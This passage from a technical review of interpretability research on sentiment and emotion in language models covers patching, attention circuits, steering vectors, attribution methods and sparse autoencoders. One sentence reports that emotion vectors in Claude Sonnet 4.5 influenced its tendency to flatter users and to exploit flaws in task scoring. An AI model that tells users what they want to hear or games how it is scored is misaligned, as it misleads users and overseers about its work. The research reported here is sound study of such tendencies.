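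| Patched positions | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma only | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

Patching the comma alone had about as much effect as patching the phrase "John hates parties" without the comma. If the attention heads had always attended to the word "hates", patching the comma would have had almost no effect.

The model relied more on punctuation when the preference was further back in the text. The researchers ended the statement of the preference with a full stop, then added irrelevant sentences about each person's hat. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The trend is clear but comes from one model and one type of story, and the longest addition, 22 tokens,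 is about the length of a sentence. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summarisation may become still more important in long texts, which goes well beyond these measurements.

This finding affects how to interpret the probing studies. Mean pooling gives a comma the same weight as any other token, and a probe on the last token can miss sentiment that the model stored at an earlier comma and retrieves only when a question requires it.

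### A nine-head circuit in GPT-2

Tigges and colleagues also traced how the smallest GPT-2 completes the film template. This model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They used path patching, which replaces only the information that passes from one chosen component to another, and worked backwards from the final token. They found nine heads that together do most of the work. The names below give the layer and then the head:

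- Heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 carry sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", in "This movie is".
- Heads 8.5, 9.2 and 9.10 carry it from "movie" to the final token.
- Heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 carry it straight from the adjective and the verb to the final token, as 9.2 also does.

The word "movie" therefore has the same role here as the comma in the stories about parties, though the route through that word has only a minor effect in such a short prompt. Patching what heads 7.1 and 7.5 contribute by that route changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%, respectively.

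The researchers then tested how much of the circuit depends on the sentiment direction. When they patched everything the circuit takes from the adjective and the verb, 97% of the answers flipped and the logit difference fell by 75%. When they patched only the sentiment direction, 58.3% flipped and the logit difference fell by 54.8%. The direction therefore accounts for almost three-quarters of the circuit's effect on the logit difference.

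The circuit leaves out the MLPs, which Tigges and colleagues examined only briefly. Some MLP neurons seem to handle negation. One in layer 3 is active on "hesitate" when a negation comes before it, as in "I would not hesitate", and one in layer 6 is active on "but" after "not bad". The nine heads explain how GPT-2 moves sentiment around in one template, but not how it works out that "not bad" is mildly positive.

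### Emotion circuits in Llama

A model may use different mechanisms to recognise anger in a text and to write angrily. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how models express emotion in writing, mainly using the 3-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.2. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write 160 everyday scenarios without emotion words, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. In one example, a manager praises a report, takes note of it or asks the writer to redo it. The researchers had Llama reply to each version with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, and saved the activation at the last token before each reply.

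A linear probe on these activations separated the six emotions perfectly at layer 0, the first of 28 layers. Di Palma and colleagues, who probed the last token of a film review, got their best results at the middle layers. The results differ because Wang and colleagues' instructions to the model named the emotion, as in "Always reply in anger."

For a given scenario and outcome, the six prompts differed only in the emotion word. Before training the probe, the researchers subtracted the average of the six activations, which removed almost everything the prompts had in common and left the effect of that word. Layer 0 includes one round of attention, so its heads could already have carried a trace of "anger" to the last token, and a probe can detect a faint trace when little else varies. Without the subtraction, the six emotions overlapped at layer 0 and formed separate clusters only from layer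 9. The perfect score at layer 0 shows that an instruction leaves an early trace, but not that Llama has inferred an emotion or planned an angry reply by that point.

#### Steering the replies

The steering experiment is more informative because the researchers removed the emotion from the instructions. At each of layers 11 to 20, they added the direction for the target emotion to the activation at the last token of the user's message. On new scenarios, 91.22% of the replies matched the target. The rate was 67.71% for surprise and above 93% for every other emotion.

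GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. They gave it the target emotion and asked whether the reply's style matched, which is easier than naming the emotion unprompted. The pushes were also fairly large. Llama's activations have 3,072 entries here, so each push was about 14% of the activation's length, and the researchers applied ten of them.

The same procedure mostly failed in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, succeeding less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust, but 93.3% of the time for happiness and 92.6% for surprise. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen harder to steer toward negative emotions, which is possible, but they don't test it. A chat model may also sound cheerful without steering, and they don't report how often unsteered replies would have counted as happy or surprised.

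#### Neurons and heads

Wang and colleagues also looked for the neurons and attention heads responsible. They ranked MLP neurons by how strongly each pushes the activation along an emotion direction. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer greatly reduced the projection onto that direction, and switching off more had much less additional effect. In Qwen, switching off the top two lowered the emotion score by 71 to 200, compared with 0.27 for two random neurons.

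This experiment is partly circular. The researchers chose neurons that push along the direction and then measured the projection onto the same direction, so some decrease was almost guaranteed. They did not measure whether the replies became less emotional.

The Qwen results are weaker still for attention heads. Switching off the top-ranked head in each layer lowered the score by an average of 107 across the six emotions, while switching off a random head lowered it by 129. With ten heads per layer, switching off the chosen heads had more effect, but switching off random ones still lowered the score by most of that amount. The paper's statement that random interventions have a negligible impact is not true of these heads.

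Amplifying the selected neurons and heads while the model writes provides better evidence. This produced the target emotion in 99.65% of Llama's replies, including every reply where the target was surprise. In Qwen, at twice the strength, the average was 66.18%, ranging from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. Amplifying these components can therefore produce emotional writing, but this does not establish that the model depends on them whenever it writes emotionally.

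### When an intervention misleads

In both studies, changing the activations changed the output, but the model may not normally use the direction in the way the experiments suggest.

#### Alignment search and unnatural activations

Alignment search looks for the direction that changes the output most when swapped, so it can find one that works for the wrong reason. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the search may overfit or push activations outside their normal range. Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the output but is 0 for all normal text. The model therefore uses neither to judge reviews.

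Alignment search could still return the direction halfway between the two coordinates. Swapping the projections would then turn a positive review's activation from (1, 0) into (0, −1). This gives the second coordinate a value it never has on normal text, and the answer changes. Directional ablation along the same direction has a similar effect, because it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5).

The ablation figures of 76% and 36% come from alignment search, so this objection applies to them. It is much weaker against the mean difference. In the example, the mean difference is the first coordinate alone, and swapping it would not affect the output. In the real model, swapping along the mean difference produced a shift of 27.5% on film reviews, compared with 0.1% for a random direction. This is good evidence that Pythia uses something close to the sentiment direction, though the size of the effect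 remains uncertain.

Overfitting is easier to check, because the result can be tested on text that wasn't used for fitting, such as real reviews. When alignment search used three dimensions instead of one, it still flipped 95.5% of the answers on the template, but the share it flipped on real reviews fell from 53.5% to 39.4%. The extra dimensions apparently captured peculiarities of the template. The single dimension may have captured some too, but it still flipped more than half of the answers on the reviews.

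#### Self-repair

An intervention can make a direction look less important than it is. When researchers switch off one component, later components sometimes compensate for part of the loss, which is known as self-repair. A swap at a single layer is especially likely to understate the direction's importance, because other directions still carry the original sentiment and later layers can use them. Removing the direction at every layer prevents the model from restoring it. Even then, Pythia classified 62% of the reviews correctly, rather than the 50% expected by chance, so it probably had some information about sentiment elsewhere, unless the researchers had missed part of the direction.

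#### One direction or several

Tigges and colleagues doubt that they have found a single universal direction for sentiment. The direction they found may be the main component shared by several more specific directions, such as those for a film's quality and a person's mood. They also found a direction for whether a word is emotionally charged. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive sentiment and x − y represents negative sentiment. An equally good description is that the model has separate positive and negative directions, and the experiments cannot show which description is right.

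Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, found that sentiment vectors capture patterns that carry over between kinds of text, but that the assumption that sentiment lies along a straight line holds only approximately.

These experiments also don't show that sentiment is separate from content. Film reviews are a poor test of this for interventions, as they are for probes, because a review's language nearly always agrees with its verdict. Tigges and colleagues measured the effects of ablation only on sentiment tasks, so they would not have detected it if removing the direction had also damaged Pythia's knowledge of what happens in the film.

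### Stricter controls and newer models

The random directions in the Pythia experiment are a rather weak control for ablation. An activation in that model has 2,560 entries, and a random direction accounts on average for 1/2,560 of its squared length, or 0.04%. Removing so little would almost always be harmless, but removing a direction that makes up a large part of the activation could do damage whatever that direction represents.

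In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in two chat versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They computed directions for eight emotions from Reddit comments. These directions span a seven-dimensional space. At one layer near the middle of each model, they removed the part of a tweet's activations that lies in this space and asked the model whether the tweet was positive or negative.

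Removing the emotion space from the 3-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 9.67 points, compared with 0.46 points for random seven-dimensional spaces. But it also changed the activations far more, by 8.10% of their squared length compared with 0.35%. When the researchers scaled down the removal so that both changes were equally large, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by only 1.10 points more than removing a random one. This extra loss was 2.39 points in the smaller model. On sentences from film reviews, it was about 0.6 points in both models, and neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

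Most of the apparent effect disappears under the fairer control, but that control also weakens the test, because to get from 8.10% down to 0.35%, the researchers could remove only about a fifth of the emotion component. The 1.10 points show that emotion directions matter more than random ones for a change of the same size, but they don't measure how much the model depends on emotion directions in total. A more informative control would remove an unrelated property that takes up as much of the activation as emotion does, and Khan and colleagues recommend such controls for future work.

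Khan and colleagues' steering results are clearer because they pushed the activations by the same amount along every direction. They computed a sentiment direction as the mean difference between positive and negative texts and pushed the activations along it by 5% of their length. For film reviews in the larger model, this changed the gap between the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative" by 2.33, compared with 0.47 for the most effective of 50 random directions. The sentiment direction also had a larger effect than all the random ones on tweets and in the smaller model. Qwen's answers are therefore especially sensitive to this direction, although, as Khan and colleagues stress, this does not prove that the model normally relies on it.

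The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the ablation experiment of Tigges and colleagues on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest result for a newer model comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. According to Khan and colleagues, the model's emotion vectors influenced its preferences and its tendencies to tell users what they want to hear and to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. These effects go well beyond classifying film reviews, but they concern how the model acts rather than how it processes text, so they do not show whether a current model still stores the sentiment of a sentence at its commas and full stops.

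## Attributing tone to words and to learned features

Attribution starts from a model's output and divides it among the things that contributed to it, whereas an intervention starts from one part of the model. Suppose a model gives "The council slashed the library budget" a tone score of −2, where 0 is neutral. A researcher can ask which words produced the −2. If the score reflects the wording, most of it should come from "slashed". If the model gives any cut to a library a negative score, more of it should come from "library budget".

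A researcher can also ask which internal features produced the score. Answering this means dividing the score among a list of features, which researchers now usually get from a sparse autoencoder.

### Dividing a score among words

Let F be the score, and let xᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent. The two simplest methods are:

- Gradient times input multiplies xᵢ by ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly.
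- Leave-one-out deletes word i, runs the model again and subtracts the new score from the old one.

Gradient times input and leave-one-out can both miss words that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the input no credit, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. A tone score can flatten in the same way when a review is full of praise. Leave-one-out has a similar problem with repetition. If either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for the maximum score, deleting just one of them leaves the score unchanged, so both words get zero credit.

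Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed integrated gradients to avoid this. The method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any text. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in xᵢ:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output. This always works out, a property known as completeness:

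Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

A real language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than as a 0 or a 1. The baseline is often an embedding of all zeros, and a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions to each entry in its embedding. Sundararajan and his co-authors approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. They advise checking that the model's score for the baseline is close to zero, because otherwise the attributions explain the difference between the input's score and an arbitrary score, rather than the input's score itself.

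### The example of "not good"

The methods disagree most clearly when words interact. Let n be 1 if "not" is present, let g be 1 if "good" is present, and let the tone score be

f = g − 2ng.

"Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −1. The gradients are ∂f/∂n = −2g and ∂f/∂g = 1 − 2n, which equal −2 and −1 when both words are present. Under leave-one-out, deleting "not" raises the score from −1 to 1, and deleting "good" raises it to 0.

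For integrated gradients with a baseline of 0, both n and g equal α along the path. The gradient for "not" is −2α, which averages −1. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2α, which averages 0.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Leave-one-out | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The leave-one-out figures correctly predict the effect of deleting a word. They don't add up to −1 because deleting either word removes the whole interaction, −2ng, so the method counts it twice. Integrated gradients splits the interaction equally, giving −1 to each word. "Good" also gets +1 for its own positive meaning, so its total is 0.

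A zero from integrated gradients means that the positive contribution of "good" and its share of the negation cancel. The word is still relevant, since deleting it would change the score. Leave-one-out is therefore the better method for finding out how an edit would change the tone. Integrated gradients is better for accounting for the whole score, but it relies on points along the path, such as half a "not" followed by half a "good", that don't correspond to any text.

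Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, also gives attributions that add up to the total change in score. It adds the words one at a time and averages each word's effect over all possible orders. Adding "good" and then "not" changes the score by +1 and then by −2. In the opposite order, "not" contributes 0 and "good" contributes −1. The averages are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", the same as with integrated gradients. But the two methods differ for the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

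Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defended integrated gradients by listing properties that an attribution should have and arguing that no other method of its type has them all. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement results, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a given class with a particular set of properties. These proofs show which rules the method obeys, but not whether its attributions for a film review match what the model would do if the review were different.

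### Checking explanations against edited reviews

An obvious way to check attributions is to delete the words with the highest ones and see whether the model's score changes. Sundararajan and his co-authors avoided such tests because deleting words also makes the input unusual, which may itself change the score. An unexpected result could therefore come from either a bad attribution or the model's handling of unusual input.

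In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) dealt with this problem by having people write the altered texts. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

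Subtracting the model's output for the original review from its output for the edited one directly measures the edit's effect. An explanation method must predict this difference without seeing the edited text. Its error is the average distance between its predictions and the measured effects.

The main experiments used BERT, a Google model from 2018, which the researchers had trained further to predict star ratings. Changing what a review said about the food from negative to positive raised the model's rating by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. The same change for service raised the model's rating by 1.42 stars but people's by only 0.98. A faithful explanation of this model should therefore give service more weight than people do, even though an explanation that matched human judgement would look more sensible.

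Abraham and his co-authors tested six methods, including two that use directions like those in the probing studies:

- TCAV multiplies the gradient by a probe's direction for a concept such as good food. It is a relative of gradient times input, with a concept in place of a word.
- INLP trains one linear probe after another for the same concept and removes each probe's direction from the activations, which amounts to repeated directional ablation.

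A crude baseline did best overall. To predict how making the food terrible would change the model's output, it used a different review with the aspect ratings that the edited review would have. The predicted effect was the model's output for this substitute minus its output for the original review. INLP tied with the baseline at predicting the direction of the effect, and only one other method matched the best result on any measure.

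The comparison slightly favored the baseline, whose inputs specified which change to predict and included estimated labels for every aspect. TCAV and two of the other methods had neither piece of information. INLP also had neither, so its tie is fairly impressive. Even so, methods that use the model's internals ought to beat one that only finds a similar review, and most of them did not.

CEBaB tests concept-level explanations, so it doesn't show how faithful integrated gradients or leave-one-out are for single words. Its edits also change facts and tone together. For example, describing the lobster as terrible changes the reported quality of the food as well as the harshness of the review. Testing attributions of tone in particular would require edits that change the tone but keep the facts, such as replacing "reduced" with "slashed".

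In a later benchmark, *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well various methods, including the gradient methods, detect whether a passage contains a given concept. For these gradient methods, they trained a classifier on a model's activations, attributed its output to tokens and combined the attributions into a score for each passage. The average AUC was 0.426 for integrated gradients and 0.246 for gradient times input, both worse than guessing.

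These poor results may reflect how the benchmark combined the token scores more than the quality of the attributions themselves. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of 0.246 into 0.754, so the scores did contain information about the concepts. Integrated gradients also satisfy completeness, which means that their sum over a passage equals the classifier's output for that passage minus its output for the baseline.

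### Attention maps as weak evidence

Each attention head assigns weights to the tokens it takes information from. These weights are another possible explanation of the model's output because they appear to show which tokens were important, though that appearance may be misleading.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, used attention maps for a model that classifies the political leaning of news articles. They started from RoBERTa, a 2019 model similar to BERT, and trained it further on news. Part of this training taught the model to give articles on the same story similar activations if their outlets shared a leaning, and different activations if the outlets were on opposite sides. They then plotted the last layer's attention from a special token at the start, which the classifier reads, to every other token.

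For 20 random articles, they compared the maps with those of a RoBERTa model trained on the same news in the ordinary way. In 13 articles, they judged that their own model picked out important people, events and emotional words and the other model did not. In one example, the highlighted words included "Ashley Judd", "worst" and "Trump". They say the maps confirm that the new training helps the model focus on politically interesting entities and recognise sentiment.

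This is weak evidence because the researchers judged the maps by eye and did not change any highlighted words to see whether the classification changed. A large weight also shows only that a head took information from a position, not what the information was or whether it moved the answer left or right. By the last layer, a position also holds information from elsewhere in the text. Tigges and colleagues found that a comma can carry the sentiment of the phrase before it, so heavy attention to "Trump" might pick up the tone of the whole sentence.

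Liu and colleagues have better evidence that the new training works. When they left out the part of the training that compares outlets on opposite sides, the model's average F1 score for predicting ideology fell from 68.59 to 61.66. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found.) But this result doesn't identify the words behind any particular classification.

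### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A score can be divided directly among the words of a text, but dividing it among a model's internal features requires identifying those features first. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this by learning directions from data, on the assumption that the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is literally true.

The autoencoder is a small network with two steps. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

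z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each feature has its own direction in W_dec, and its strength in z determines how much of that direction goes into the sum. Training collects activations from a large amount of text and adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths and pushes most to zero, so that only a few features are active at each token. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest strengths, or set every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The training uses no labels, so if a feature for harsh wording appears, it is because it helps reconstruct activations.

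Autoencoders are attractive for separating facts from tone because the directions they learn need not be at right angles. In the earlier example, directional ablation removed 1.4 units of the fact part, (1.8, 1, −0.4), along with the 2 units of tone. An autoencoder that had learned the two directions separately would give the tone feature a strength of 2 and the fact feature about 2.1. Setting the tone feature to zero would leave the fact part unchanged.

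The same decomposition can be used to attribute a tone score to individual features. For a linear probe, a feature's contribution is its strength times the projection of its direction onto the probe's weights. The model's final output is not linear in the features, so researchers can use the same methods as for words, switching features off one at a time or integrating gradients over their strengths. Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct remains as an error term, which may contain some of the tone.

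All of this depends on whether the autoencoder has learned those directions. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that it has, because many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

### How a feature gets its label

An autoencoder may have a million features, and each newly trained one is a direction identified only by a number. Researchers usually have a language model label them. For each feature, the model compares texts in which the feature is strong with texts in which it is weak, then describes what the first group has in common.

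Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, also score each feature's label. They group texts by the feature's highest activation in each text, give a Gemini model ten examples with the most active words marked, and ask it for a label of at most 20 words. They then give the model the label and 50 texts, and it predicts which group each text came from. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true groups, where 1 is a perfect match.

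A feature's label can describe the wrong thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The feature may also track a confound. In the same study, one feature distinguished ChatGPT texts from human texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space, so the feature may have detected this difference rather than one in writing style.

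Finally, a feature may be inactive on some texts that fit its label, even if the label fits every text on which it is active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and counted how often the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with very good labels, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. When people compared the new texts that did not activate a feature with the original examples, they judged 79% to be indistinguishable from them, close to the 83% for genuine examples, so the new texts were mostly fair tests.

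Only about 6% of the well-labelled features failed this badly, but the researchers had first excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, and features for tone could well be among them. Wider autoencoders also did worse on average. One known cause is that a specific feature can replace a general one. For example, a feature for algebra can be active while the feature for mathematics is inactive. A feature for anger might likewise be inactive on angry complaints about parcels because another feature covers those. Switching off the anger feature would then leave much of the model's information about anger intact.

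### Features for attitude and writing style

Researchers have found sparse features that seem relevant to tone, but the features' labels often combine tone with something else. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list features that earlier work extracted from news headlines and speeches in the US Congress. "Direct requests or demands" is a kind of persuasive wording, and "phrases emphasizing negation or absence" is close to grammatical polarity. "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" combines an attitude, a target and a topic. None of these is a general feature for positive or negative sentiment, and the last one suggests that an autoencoder does not necessarily separate what a speaker says from the side they take.

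Dugan and colleagues have run the most thorough test of such features on writing behaviour, using them to detect whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They took published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and recorded each feature's highest strength in a text at four layers. A sparse logistic regression then classified each text from these strengths. A second version used only features whose labels scored above 0.7. The table compares the AUCs of both versions with those of a Gemma model the researchers trained for the task and a classifier based on more than 930 style statistics, such as punctuation and parts of speech.

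| Test texts | Specially trained Gemma | All sparse features | Well-labelled features only | Style statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.952 | 0.819 |
| New texts, first set | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.938 | 0.801 |
| New texts, second set | 0.856 | 0.942 | 0.882 | 0.777 |
| New texts, third set | 0.936 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.775 |

The specially trained model scored highest on familiar texts, while the full set of sparse features did so on all three sets of new ones. Restricting the classifier to well-labelled features lowered its score by 0.02 to 0.06, but the drop was much smaller on the new texts when the researchers first adapted the autoencoders to the task's training texts. The restricted classifier then scored 0.968, 0.953 and 0.945 on the new sets.

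These are good results for a classifier whose reasons people can read. However, fine-tuning may have made the Gemma model rely on peculiarities of the training texts, and the sparse features came from a model that had not been fine-tuned. The advantage could therefore have come from the sparse features or from leaving the model's weights unchanged. Comparing the sparse features with a plain probe on the same activations would test which explanation is right.

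### Comparison with plain probes and mean differences

Kantamneni and colleagues made that comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising happiness in tweets. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and trained ordinary probes on the layer 20 activation at the last token. For the sparse version, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

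The researchers tested whether adding sparse features to the available methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then applied it to test data, because comparing many autoencoders and reporting only the best would favour them unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected sparse features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Sparse features also didn't help on average when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

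They also tended to do worse on new kinds of text. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words.

The study also shows how easily a weak baseline can make a method look good. Sparse probes that could use every token outperformed ordinary probes that could use only the last one on 19.6% of the datasets tested. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

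AxBench supports a similar conclusion about detection and also tests steering. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of existing sparse features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, a choice that should, if anything, favour those features. They had a language model write texts containing each concept. They then measured detection by AUC and steering by a score from 0 to 2, which is high only if the output contains the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently.

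| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Much of the autoencoders' failure at detection comes from the labels. When the researchers ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated 144 training texts, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Sparse features still did worse than the mean difference and about as well as counting words. The success of word counts means that the benchmark mostly tests concepts with a characteristic vocabulary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract properties. Tone is often such a property, so its features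 may be harder to find by label than the average in this table suggests.

The steering results illustrate the distinction Yao and colleagues draw between classifier weights and displacements. The linear probe detects concepts as well as the mean difference does, but adding its direction to the activations steers the model less than half as well. Choosing sparse features by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering.

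*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench underrated sparse features. The paper labelled features by matching them to the tags users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering by sparse features still did worse than prompting but came close to LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute and scored 0.615 in AxBench.

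This shows that some sparse features steer much better than the AxBench average. But Jørgensen and Hansen filtered for features that seemed likely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. The tags were also mostly topics, such as "baseball". AxBench fixed its concepts first and then tested whatever feature went with each one, as a researcher who wants to steer sarcasm would have to do.

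### Finding properties nobody had named

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong tasks, detection and steering, in which the researcher names the concept at the start. If labelled texts are available, a probe can use all the information in the activation, while a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction contains no more than that and usually less. They argue that sparse features are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept, for example by asking what makes people click on a headline.

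Dugan and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if it is familiar. They cite earlier work in which a feature for being surprised or shocked predicted engagement with news, and a feature for food safety predicted lower restaurant ratings. To build a probe for surprise, a researcher would have to think of it first.

The distinction explains most of the conflicting results, though researchers can also make discoveries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the full stops in the ChatGPT texts through a sparse feature, then found the same thing by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. They acknowledge that a single probe gives only one direction, while an autoencoder can separate the differences between two kinds of text into several features. That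 would help in studying tone, since loaded articles may differ from neutral ones in anger, sarcasm, word length and topic all at once.

Once a feature has suggested a property, the researcher can test that property with labelled texts and a plain probe. For instance, the feature for criticism of Congress could be responding to complaints, to Congress or to the word "inaction". The researcher could distinguish these using speeches that criticise someone else's inaction and speeches that report Congress's inaction without complaint.

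## Changing context while the wording stays fixed

Texts that differ in emotion nearly always differ in vocabulary too, so a probe or a sparse feature may pick up individual words rather than what they mean together. Researchers can reduce this problem by changing only one word or number that alters the emotional meaning of the rest. If the activations then differ at a later token that both texts share, like the full stop in the library example, the difference comes from the context.

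Sofroniew and colleagues used this design on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and so had access to its activations.

### Extracting 171 emotion vectors

For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This made about 205,000 stories. The instructions prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations.

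The researchers ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If μₑ is the average for emotion e and μ̄ is the average over all the emotions, the difference

dₑ = μₑ − μ̄

leaves out whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. Some of these differences still reflected properties unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected emotionally neutral dialogues and used PCA to find the main directions p₁, p₂, … along which their activations vary, keeping enough of them to cover half the variance. They then removed those directions:

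vₑ = dₑ − Σ (dₑ · pⱼ) pⱼ.

The paper calls the resulting vectors emotion vectors. The uncorrected vectors gave the same broad findings with more noise. Unless stated otherwise, the findings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

#### How much the vocabulary explains

Banning the word "nervous" doesn't keep out other words associated with nervousness. Characters wipe their palms on their jeans in two of the five "nervous" stories printed in the paper, but also in a "guilty" story and a "desperate" one.

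Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much such vocabulary can explain. The method uses static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. It averages these lists over each story, which ignores word order and involves no language model. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication by Ogunlana, written by the open model Qwen2.5-7B from the same instructions.

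On new topics, the averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Their accuracy in choosing among all 12 emotions was 41% to 51%, compared with 8% for guessing. Directions built from the emotion words alone, without stories, still had a mean AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

Accurate classification of such stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents emotions as anything more than word associations. The arrangement of the vectors is also weak evidence, because Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expect a simple embedding model to show something similar. The main axis along which Claude's emotion vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the next correlates at 0.66 with ratings of intensity. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test the prompts in which the wording stays nearly constant,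 and considers these prompts and the steering experiments most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

### One changed word or number

Sofroniew and colleagues used a template in which a user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and changed only the dose. They measured projections onto the "afraid" and "calm" vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before Claude's reply. They report that as the dose increased to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" projection rose and the "calm" projection fell.

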